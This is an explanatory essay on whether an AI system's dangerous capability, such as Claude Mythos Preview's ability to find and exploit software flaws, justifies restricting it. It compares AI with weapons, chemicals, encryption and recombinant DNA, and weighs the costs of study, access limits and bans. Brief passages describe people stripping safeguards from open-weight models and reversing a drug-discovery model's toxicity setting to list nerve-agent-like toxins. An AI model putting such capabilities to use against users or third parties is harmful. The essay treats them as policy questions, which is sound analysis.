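# Potential harm and actual harm from AI: when a dangerous capability is reason enough to restrict it

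## What the argument says and the terms it needs

The argument from potential harm is that a technology's ability to cause grave harm is enough reason to restrict it, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic declined to make a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions no attack carried out with the model, but the company feared what would follow once such abilities spread.

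Deciding when to restrict an AI capability is hard because AI systems change faster than anyone can gather evidence about their effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Anyone who relies on the argument from potential harm has chosen to act early.

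### The argument in steps

With hacking as the example, the argument runs like this:

1. The system can do X (find flaws in widely used software and write programs that take advantage of them).
2. X could cause grave harm, as a weapon can.
3. Governments and companies may restrict whatever could cause grave harm before it does so.
4. Therefore they may restrict the system.

Testing can settle whether the system can do X. Whether X could cause grave harm depends on many things outside the system, such as how fast people repair their software and who wants to attack it. The claim that this potential harm justifies restricting the system is a moral and political principle, which no test of a model can establish.

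The main difficulty is what "could" means. A set of lock picks could open a room where someone keeps a rifle, and the rifle could kill a dozen people. In that loose sense, lock picks could cause grave harm, and so could much of what a hardware shop sells. If this kind of possibility is enough to justify restriction, nearly everything can be restricted. If the harm must instead be reasonably likely, someone has to show that it is, and demonstrating what the system can do is no longer enough.

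Comparing an AI model to a weapon makes this gap easier to miss. Most people already accept that a state may keep nerve gas out of private hands without waiting for a death, and the comparison may lead them to treat the model the same way. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, publicly compared advanced AI models to nuclear weapons in June 2026, according to *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The War on the Rocks essay *When the world's at stake* calls Mythos Anthropic's "nuclear moment" but concedes that no software flaw has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

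The conclusion is also only that a government may restrict a system. To show that it *ought* to, one needs the further premise that restricting the system would do more good than the alternatives.

### The terms, with a locksmith's tools

Lock picks are *dual-use*, which means they are useful for both peaceful and harmful ends. A locksmith uses them to let in a tenant who has lost her keys, and a burglar uses them to break in while she is out. Their *capability* is what they can do when someone tries to get them to do it, so picks lying in a drawer still have it. The definition in Bengio and colleagues' glossary also covers how well the thing performs and under what conditions. A set of picks may open a cheap padlock in seconds but never open a bank's deposit box. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone misuse it, like the weakness in the padlock. An *exploit* is a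 working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, like the technique used to pick the padlock.

*Potential harm* is harm that a capability could lead to if combined with the necessary people, circumstances and other means. Lock picks, for example, can lead to a burglary if there is also a thief, an empty house and a lock of the right type. *Realised harm* is injury, loss or damage that has happened and that someone can trace at least partly to the technology, as when silver has been stolen and scratches inside the lock show that it was picked. OECD's *Name it to tame it* makes much the same distinction between an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an "AI incident", an event that directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm in these definitions includes injury, property damage, violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure.

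The OECD also describes potential harm as a risk or likelihood, but it helps to separate the two. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £10,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing £1 million both give an expected loss of £100, though a household that the larger loss would ruin has reason to fear it more. Someone who knows what lock picks could do, but nothing about who buys them, can identify the potential harm but can't estimate the risk.

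*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A researcher could measure the uplift from lock picks by giving them to half of a group of beginners, leaving the other half with screwdrivers and online videos, and counting the doors each half opens. *Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds beyond what exists without it. A large uplift may add little risk. Beginners with picks might open five times as many doors, but if nearly all the town's burglars break windows, the picks will add few burglaries. Even a modest uplift can add a lot of risk if the lock was the only thing keeping thieves out.

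*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals and filters. They don't reduce what the model can do, but they make it harder for people to misuse it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Its developer can't ensure that users keep the safeguards in place, and nobody can undo the release.

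Governments apply their own licence check through *export controls*, which require a licence before a technology is shared with foreigners or sent abroad. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules saying that a serious threat may justify action before anyone has proved it. The permission to restrict whatever could cause grave harm is one of the stronger rules in that family, because it applies however unlikely the harm is.

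### Study, limits on access, or prohibition

"Restrict" covers many measures, some far more burdensome than others. Potential harm may justify study and preparation, meaning tests, warnings and fixes for weaknesses. It may justify limits on access, such as identity checks, filters or release only to selected users. Or it may justify a ban on making or having the system. Debaters often give reasons that support one of these measures and then conclude that a different one is justified.

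Suppose a town council learns of a new pick that opens every lock in town. If a gang got hold of it, the town would lose £10 million in a year. Honest locksmiths' use of the pick is worth £2 million a year. The figures below are made up, and each measure is considered separately.

| Measure | Share of the loss it prevents | Yearly cost | Chance of the gang getting the pick above which the measure pays |
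|---|---|---|---|
| Study the pick and replace the weakest locks | half | £20,000 | 0.4% |
| Sell only to licensed locksmiths | four fifths | £60,000 | 0.75% |
| Ban the pick | all | £2 million | 20% |

The last column divides each measure's cost by the loss it would prevent if the gang had the pick. For the ban, that is £2 million divided by £10 million. If the council puts the chance that the gang has the pick at 1%, licensing and replacing locks are both worth their cost, but the ban would cost £20 for every £1 it saved. All three measures address the same fear, that the pick could empty every house in town. That fear is enough to justify the study but far from enough to justify the ban. Campaigners who go straight from "we cannot rule out disaster" to a ban have missed this, and so have opponents who show that a ban would be absurd and conclude that nobody needs to test anything.

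Prohibition is sometimes easier to defend than milder measures. If honest use of the pick were worth only £10,000 a year, a ban would be justified at a chance of 0.1%, which is lower than either of the milder measures would need. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, cite DeepNude, an application that removes people's clothing in photographs, as a real example of a capability that society should prefer not to exist. People who give extra weight to irreparable losses will also act at lower odds than the table shows, whichever measure they are considering.

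### Limit the capability or regulate the use

Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that limits on capabilities are sometimes warranted. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means, uses them to cause harm and then faces a response, and they prefer to intervene late in it where possible. Police mostly catch criminals after the fact, when they can see who did what, whereas a limit on a tool affects everybody who uses it. The pair concede that such limits are often blunt, but accept them where the harm is large, later measures fall short and the limit can be narrow. One of their cases is a drug-discovery program in which two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. Within hours the program, running on a 2015 laptop, had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than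 the nerve agent VX. These were predictions, and a poisoner would still have to make the substance. Anderljung and Hazell therefore propose filters and logs on the software but expect more from checks on orders at the companies that synthesise chemicals. They go further in a shorter piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, and say that for some systems the right decision will be not to develop them.

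Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who heads the company Answer.AI, would regulate uses of AI and leave general tools alone. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a pen or a computer will never be used for harm, and that the same is true of a general-purpose AI model. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a comment on a California bill about large models, Howard (2024) also compares these models to word processors, calculators and web browsers. He says that if the makers of such tools were liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded lawyers could make them. He wants the law to deal with people who do harm and with risky applications in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He also suggests securing the points an attack would have to pass through, such as chemical laboratories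 and DNA printers, and requiring operators to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

A trained model is a list of numbers, and running it means multiplying that list with others. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, separates *release*, which gives the numbers and code to someone else, from *deployment*, which uses them in a running system, and argues that only deployment can do direct harm. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict who can get a model. Howard grants that people can use the numbers to do harm, and that nobody can control who copies or alters a model once it is released. A law on deployment then depends on finding whoever deploys the model, which is easy if it is a hospital but hard if it is a criminal running a downloaded copy at home.

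Howard's argument about power is harder to answer. He reasons that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a general model is to keep people from using it directly and offer them a narrow, supervised service. The few companies that hold the full model then have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. Others will steal the model or train their own. In 2023 Howard expected training to cost around $100 million, which most governments and many companies could afford. A more dangerous model strengthens the case for restriction, but it also makes control by a handful of people more alarming. Howard still held this view in June 2026, when he wrote that the use of AI to improve AI should be opened up and democratised as much as possible (quoted in Willison, 2026).

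Andrew Ng, a former leader of Google's AI research, makes a similar case with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, argues that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, so regulators should look at blenders. Ng does not reject every limit. Ng (2026), in *Open platforms beat power plays*, denies that Anthropic has built anything like a bomb and opposes export controls on its models, but finds the company's own restrictions on hacking and bioweapons well justified. Anthropic, too, denies wanting a ban on open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recounts that the company said so in July 2026, days after a letter defending such models that 235 companies eventually signed. The talk of pens and bombs makes the disagreement about filters on a company's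 own service seem larger than it is. The harder disputes are over models that anyone can download, and over whether a government may hold back a general tool before anyone has misused it.

### What a judge of the argument has to ask

1. In which respects is the system like a weapon, and do those respects bear on whether to restrict it?
2. What did earlier restrictions on dual-use technology achieve, and what did they cost?
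3. What can the model do when skilled testers try to get it to do harmful things?
4. What can people do with the model that they could not do with the tools they already had?
5. How much risk does that add, given the other obstacles an attacker faces and the defences in place?
6. What harm has already happened, and how much would the existing records have missed?
7. Do the answers justify study and preparation, limits on access, or prohibition, and who has to prove the case?
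8. By that standard, were the restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 justified?

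## How to test a comparison between AI and a weapon

People who call an AI model a weapon are usually arguing by analogy. They reason that governments may restrict weapons before they hurt anyone, and that the model is like a weapon, so governments may restrict it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments: two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too, though this is never certain. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) notes that people use analogies to apply inferences from a familiar case to a new one. This saves a lot of thought when the two cases work alike, but it misleads people when they don't.

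### What makes an analogy good

Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that lines of the same length do too.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good analogy. The two things must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not be known to lack any essential feature of the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these conditions helpful but too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed that lightning,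 too, would be attracted to metal points. His guess was reasonable, even though he knew of no causal link between those likenesses and the attraction to metal points. Which features are essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, reduced the requirements to two in 2010. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the original case, so they have to be the ones that explain it. Second, we must have reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases should prevent it.

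Courts reason this way when they decide whether to extend a precedent. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would hurt someone and she had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose bad repair made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it when a defective crane hurt a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The crane case lacked one of the reasons for liability, even though a crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle does.

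Applied to AI and weapons, the test has four steps:

1. Name the conclusion. "Treat it like a gun" could mean registering the model, checking who buys access or imprisoning people who have a copy.
2. Ask why that conclusion holds for the weapon.
3. Check whether those reasons hold for the AI system.
4. Look for differences that would defeat the conclusion, such as a restriction that works on metal but not on files.

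The steps show which facts to look for, though the philosopher John Norton would be right to say they can't replace those facts. He doubts that any general scheme can sort good analogies from bad ones, and would object that whether an analogy is good depends entirely on the facts of each case.

The conclusion also determines how good the analogy has to be. An analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation, or it may make the idea probable. One worrying resemblance to a weapon may therefore justify testing a model, but not banning it.

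### Why the law doesn't wait for an injury

Governments restrict guns, explosives, nerve agents and the material for nuclear bombs before anyone has misused them. Four features help to explain why.

*Destructive purpose.* The U.S. regulations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, define a chemical weapon largely by its owner's intent. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same chemical may therefore be either a weapon or a factory's raw material.

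*Few further steps to harm.* The treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. According to the *Annex on Chemicals* from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, a chemical may belong on the strictest list because it is lethal enough to use as a weapon, or because it can be made into another chemical on that list in a single technological stage. Nuclear safeguards work similarly. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade defines "direct-use material" as material that can be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or transmutation, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

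*Few peaceful uses.* Chemicals on the strictest list have little or no permitted use. Chemicals on the second list are used in flame retardants, dyes and printing ink, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2003). The third list includes chemicals that factories may produce in large commercial quantities, even if armies have used them as weapons. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is on the third list because manufacturers need it to make plastics.

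*Scarcity and traceability.* Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Uranium-235 fuels both civilian reactors and bombs, so inspectors keep account of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also sets a "detection time", the longest that a diversion of material may go undiscovered. Both standards depend on inspectors being able to weigh the material and notice when some is missing.

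Purpose, closeness to harm and lack of peaceful use affect whether a restriction is fair. Scarcity affects whether it will work, because controlling a dangerous thing that is easy to copy may be pointless, even though the thing is no safer.

### Crimes of possession

The law goes furthest in acting on potential harm when it punishes someone merely for having a dangerous thing. Markus Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, reports that New York had 153 possession offences, which accounted for one in five prison or jail sentences there in 1998. Dubber objects that such laws redefine crime as the threat of harm. He also argues that possession is so easy to detect and prove that it has replaced vagrancy as a charge for removing people the authorities consider undesirable. Child and Hunt, in *Risk, pre-emption, and the limits of the criminal law*, describe a wider literature that finds criminal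 law moving from punishing harm towards punishing risk.

The basic objection to punishing someone for having a dangerous object is that it is unfair, because it denies him the chance to decide not to use it. This objection is weaker if he already intends a crime, or if he has left a loaded gun where a child can reach it, because then he has already done something wrong. It is also weaker if the object could kill so many people that waiting for a criminal act would be reckless.

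In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an argument similar to the one from potential harm. Federal agents had found that Staples's rifle could fire automatically because someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted military parts. This made it a machine gun, and having an unregistered one carried up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him and that he didn't know it could. The government replied that because guns are dangerous, anyone who owns one should expect strict regulation and bear the risk of being wrong about whether it complies.

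Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, disagreed. He reasoned that people can innocently own dangerous things. Americans had a long tradition of lawful gun ownership, and about half of their homes had a gun. Cars are also dangerous and heavily regulated, but the court would hesitate to assume that Congress wanted to imprison a driver who didn't know his exhaust exceeded the legal limit. Grenades were different, because nobody would be surprised to learn that owning them isn't innocent. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Staples knew what his rifle could do.

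This was a narrow ruling on how to read one statute. It left the registration requirement in place, and Congress remained free to drop the need to prove knowledge. It does show that even a gun can be dangerous without being suspect. Filing down the stop is similar to removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. The court noted that owners could convert virtually any semi-automatic rifle into a machine gun, so a rule for "convertible" guns would have covered nearly all of these rifles. A rule for models that "could be made dangerous" might be too broad in the same way. The comparison fails when it comes to copying, because a model stripped of its safeguards is a file that others can copy, whereas converting a rifle produces only one machine gun.

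The law is more lenient with lock picks. TOOOL's *Lockpicking Laws in the United States*, a guide by a group of lockpicking enthusiasts, quotes the laws state by state. In most states, having burglary tools is a crime only if one intends to use them for a crime. Nevada treats possession as initial evidence of intent, except for tradesmen in their own shops. California requires anyone who supplies a lock pick to record the recipient's name, address and identification, and keep the record for a year. Kansas once had a law whose text had no intent requirement, but the court in *State v. Hart* (1967) read one into it.

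The nearest precedent for software is the Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* says the treaty's drafters debated at length which hacking tools to cover. They feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove a case if the treaty covered only tools made exclusively for crime. But if it covered every tool, only the owner's intention would separate a criminal from a security tester. They settled on tools designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, and required an intent to use them for it. Tools for authorised testing are exempt. A general AI model would normally fall outside this definition, but one retrained to write ransomware could meet it.

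These objections matter most for a ban on having a model, which would create a new possession offence for which people could be jailed. They matter much less for a rule like California's that makes sellers keep records, or for a company that turns some customers away, since those customers lose only a purchase.

### Scoring AI on the same features

The table compares six things on the four features. The scores are rough judgements.

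| | Destructive purpose? | Few further steps to harm? | Few peaceful uses? | Scarce and traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Mostly | Yes, with ammunition | Partly: hunting, sport and defence | Partly: serial numbers, but many guns |
| Fissile material | Partly: bombs or reactor fuel | Partly: someone must still build the bomb | Partly: reactors and research | Yes |
| A single exploit | Often, though testers write them too | Yes, if the target still has the flaw | Partly: testing and proving that a flaw is real | No |
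| Encryption software | No | No: it hides information | No | No |
| Pathogen research | No | Partly: someone must grow and spread the organism | No: vaccines and treatments | Partly: samples yes, published findings no |
| A general AI model | No | Varies: fewer in hacking than in biology | No | Partly: yes on a company's servers, no once downloaded |

Adding up the scores would repeat the mistake about the swans, because different features support different conclusions. The general model's row is similar to the one for pathogen research and very different from the one for guns. Governments could still restrict the model, as they have at times restricted both encryption and pathogen research.

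The table also leaves out the size of the harm. A virus that spreads easily between people may need strict control even though scientists study it to save lives, because one accident could kill a great many people. If an AI model could do damage on that scale, pathogen research is a better comparison than a gun.

Suppose someone compares AI to guns to argue that sellers should check who gets access to a model. Sellers check gun buyers because a buyer can shoot someone soon after leaving the shop, with no special skill. This reason partly applies to a model that writes working exploits on request. However, nearly all of a gun's uses involve shooting, whereas most people who use a general model want help with ordinary work. Checking everyone who uses the model would therefore burden many more innocent people. Checking only those who want its most dangerous functions would be closer to a gun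 check.

Explosives such as dynamite resemble AI more closely, because they can be used both to build and to kill. *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, recounts that Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for demolition and tunnelling. Within three years the Prussian army was using it against French fortifications. The French could not respond in kind, because their government insisted on licensing production and the paperwork was unfinished when war broke out. The essay concludes that AI tools with similarly mixed uses should be widely available, especially to people who defend against misuse. It compares dangerous AI to mustard gas, which never had any purpose but destruction, and recommends international agreement on AI of that kind.

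The dynamite comparison can support licensing just as well. A quarry can buy explosives under licence, and the public is safer because a stranger can't buy them as easily. The choice between the two conclusions depends on whether defenders would get the tool under a licence and whether attackers would get it anyway. The comparison also misses that a model can be used again after an attack, unlike a stick of dynamite.

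Nuclear controls rely on fissile material being hard to get, but a trained model's weights are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The advanced chips used to train the largest models are a better match for fissile material, since few firms can make them and officials can count them. But Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that counting chips misses much of the danger. They report that Ukrainian forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Nuclear-style controls might therefore slow the training of the largest models without affecting small, purpose-built military systems.

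### A weapon or a workshop

An exploit does one kind of damage to one kind of target, so it is fair to compare it to a weapon. A model that can write exploits is more like a skilled worker, because it can also repair the flaw an exploit targets or write a payroll program. *Mythos*, a blog post by the security company Truesec, points out that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came with general improvements in reasoning and understanding code.

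Societies punish locksmiths for burglary, not for being able to open doors, and some license the trade, as North Carolina does. Workshops can be regulated too, as when American law requires gun manufacturers to have licences. The comparison therefore supports rules on who may do certain work and for whom, more than a ban on the tools.

We tolerate dangerous skills in people partly because skilled people are scarce. They take years to train, need sleep, can refuse a job and can go to prison. An AI model differs in three ways.

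An ability that is manageable in one person may be unmanageable in a thousand copies of a model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, though running the copies takes computers and money. As an invented example, suppose that one expert finds one serious flaw a week, and that a country's companies can repair 200 a week. The companies could cope with a single expert working for criminals. But a thousand copies of a model, each as good as the expert and each finding a different flaw, would find 1,000 a week. Even if the companies learned of every flaw immediately, the number left unrepaired would grow by 800 a week.

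Models are also fast. Truesec describes a model finding a flaw and producing a working exploit while the target's repair is still waiting for a committee's approval. Defenders benefit from the same speed only if they can install repairs quickly. Power stations and water plants often can't, because changes to their equipment need slow safety checks.

Lastly, a model can let people without a skill do work that requires it. Truesec cites Anthropic's account of engineers without formal security training who asked Mythos to find serious flaws and had complete, working exploits the next morning. Truesec sells security services and Anthropic sells the model, so both have reasons to make it sound impressive. The users were also engineers rather than complete beginners. But a locksmith's apprentice can't open a bank vault after one night, so the comparison to an ordinary skilled worker fails if a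 model gives its users that kind of help.

How far the workshop comparison fails depends on who controls the model. A model on a company's servers is like a worker whose employer can turn clients away and keep records of the work. Once anyone can download the model, nobody fills the employer's role. The comparison is therefore a good reply to a proposal to ban all capable models, but a weak one to a proposal to limit who can get a copy.

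### "Cyberweapon" and "weaponization"

The word "cyberweapon" can refer to an exploit, a model that can write one, or a complete attack program with a chosen target. Some officials have called Mythos a cyberweapon. Truesec considers that word more frightening but less interesting than the truth, which it says is that attacks that used to require experts will become common. Readers can check how many people are able to attack, and how often they do, without deciding what counts as a weapon.

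American officials have a similar problem with "weaponization". Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, find that they often imply a meaning without specifying one. President Biden's executive order on AI cited the risk of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, but set its threshold by the amount of computation used in training, at 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and trained models, again largely on the basis of computation. Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had to show that the danger had passed before abandoning the rule, because the harm it was supposed to prevent had never been defined.

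One proposed definition counts AI as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do either. Materially helping to bring about these effects also counts. The definition applies regardless of a model's size, so it can cover a small model trained on Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for recognising radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining before it could identify military targets.

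This definition is clearer than leaving the word undefined, but its "or" means that capability alone can satisfy it. A model that can produce exploits for unknown flaws therefore counts as weaponised whatever its developer intends, even if only security testers ever use it. The Convention on Cybercrime would treat those testers' tools as legitimate. The two also appeal to international humanitarian law, which they describe as concerned with how people use a tool and to what effect. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that doesn't depend on use.

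A definition can't settle whether to restrict anything. If "weaponised" means only that a model could cause harm, then "governments should restrict weaponised AI" repeats the argument from potential harm.

### How fear affects the comparison

Comparing a model to a nuclear bomb also changes how people feel about it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people judged hazards partly by how much they dreaded them. They dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and also worried about risks that were new or hard to observe. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings mostly followed annual deaths, placed it 20th.

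Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described another influence, the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and his colleagues found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about fifteen times as many. The news covers accidents but not most deaths from disease. An AI that breaks into computers by itself is new and seems hard to control, and films contain many vivid examples of machines that attack people.

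One way to test a comparison between AI and a weapon is to restate the argument without naming the weapon. For example, "This is a digital nuclear weapon" becomes "This model can find flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, and some of those flaws may take months to repair." If the case for a restriction now seems weak, it depended on the word "nuclear".

But a frightening thing may still be dangerous. Slovic argued that the public was not simply wrong, because ordinary people care about things that a count of yearly deaths leaves out, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe and whether those exposed to it had any choice. Availability can also make people too calm about a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet, because they have no examples to remember.

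A technology can do great harm without looking like a weapon. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, warned that adding lead to petrol would endanger public health. Changing Lanes recounts that others dismissed her concerns, and that leaded petrol remained standard for another fifty years, damaging the brains of children who breathed the exhaust.

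## What earlier restrictions on dual-use technology show

People who want to restrict AI early often cite histories like that of lead, which stayed in petrol for half a century after Alice Hamilton warned against it. Their opponents prefer the history of encryption, which the American government treated as a munition until the 1990s and now urges its own officials to use. Both histories are true, but each side picks the one that suits it, so it is fairer to look at several together and ask how much each one shows.

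### Judging a restriction by what did not happen

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a footbridge is too weak for another year of ordinary traffic. The town closes it, and a year later it is still standing. If the barrier kept everyone off, the bridge would have stood whether or not it was weak, so the chance that it is weak is still 50%. The town can't tell whether the mayor is right that the closure saved the bridge or a shopkeeper who lost customers is right that there was never anything wrong with it.

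The town learns more if some people get past the barrier. Suppose so many people climbed over it that a weak bridge would have had a 60% chance of falling. If the bridge is still standing, the chance that it is weak drops to about 29%. Suppose the town then reopens the bridge, and a weak one would certainly fall within a year of ordinary traffic. If the bridge survives that year, it was sound, unless someone repaired it in the meantime.

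When a restricted technology causes no disaster, it can be hard to tell whether the restriction prevented one or the technology was less dangerous than feared. The record is better evidence if people could get the technology despite the restriction, if some places did not restrict it, or if the restriction later ended. Even then, the absence of harm is weak evidence unless the harm would have come fairly soon and someone would have noticed it.

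### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American spy agencies feared that the spread of good encryption abroad would stop them from reading the foreign messages they intercepted. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), senior officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of this access, and used export controls to delay the loss and monitor what companies were developing. The police had a similar fear at home. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), the FBI director told the Senate that widespread unbreakable encryption would "devastate" the fight against crime and terrorism. He wanted a trusted third party to hold a spare key that the police could get with a court's permission.

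Encryption had caused the police little trouble by the end of 1996. It had frustrated the FBI's court-approved surveillance 5 times in 1995 and 12 times in 1996. FBI director Louis Freeh also mentioned a laptop that police seized in Manila, which held a terrorist's encrypted files about a plot to blow up 11 airliners.

Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but a company needed a licence from the State Department to sell strong encryption abroad, as if it were selling arms. The government generally allowed exports of products with 40-bit keys. Such a key is a string of 40 binary digits, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and every extra digit doubles the number. The National Research Council reports that in January 1996 a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days, using one $83,000 computer that could have tried every possible key in 15 days. At that speed,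 trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in late 1996. His administration allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to most countries in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. By January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

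For more than a decade afterwards, encryption hardly affected American wiretaps. The Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market research centre, counted 32,539 wiretap orders from 2001 to 2014, and investigators encountered encryption they could not decipher in only 15 of them. Then phone makers and messaging apps began encrypting messages by default. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 525 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption. They could not read the messages in 486, equal to 28% of all wiretaps judges authorised that year.

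Freeh's forecast about wiretaps therefore came true, though much later than he implied. His forecast about crime is harder to check, because the courts count the messages investigators could not read but not the crimes they could have prevented. The figures also leave out cases in which investigators expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap. Wiretaps still led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3% more than the year before.

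Encryption also protects people from spies and criminals. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into telephone companies and stole customers' call records. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, told senior officials in its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which nobody but the sender and recipient can read.

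The controls did lasting damage to web security. To comply, engineers in the 1990s built a deliberately weak "export-grade" mode into the software that secures websites, and many websites never removed it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) showed how an attacker who could intercept a visitor's connection could trick the website into using this mode. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. In early 2015, the attack would have worked on 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites, some fifteen years after the government dropped the rules that the weak mode was built to satisfy.

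Supporters of the controls pointed out that few people abroad used encryption. The National Research Council's committee replied that few Americans used it either, though no law stopped them, so use abroad may have been low because people there didn't think much about security, rather than because of the controls.

The committee still concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, and hardly any foreign company built encryption into ordinary software. Critics cited a survey that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, but many of them were separate programs that most people would find inconvenient to use. The major powers wrote their own encryption, which American export controls could not affect.

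Export controls on software can delay ordinary users abroad while doing little to stop a capable state. It is much harder to say whether the delay was worthwhile. The drawbacks are public, but any benefit came from foreign messages that American spies could keep reading, and outsiders can't count those.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from animal viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, perhaps cancer. Nobody had fallen ill from such an experiment, and few laboratories could do one yet.

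In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The letter had no legal force, but researchers generally complied. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few kinds of experiment remained off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its funding.

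The NIH began to relax these rules within three years and relaxed them further in the 1980s. By 1982, doctors could prescribe human insulin made by altered bacteria. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments scientists had done with recombinant DNA had endangered public health. The delay did little lasting damage to the field either. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976 and 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

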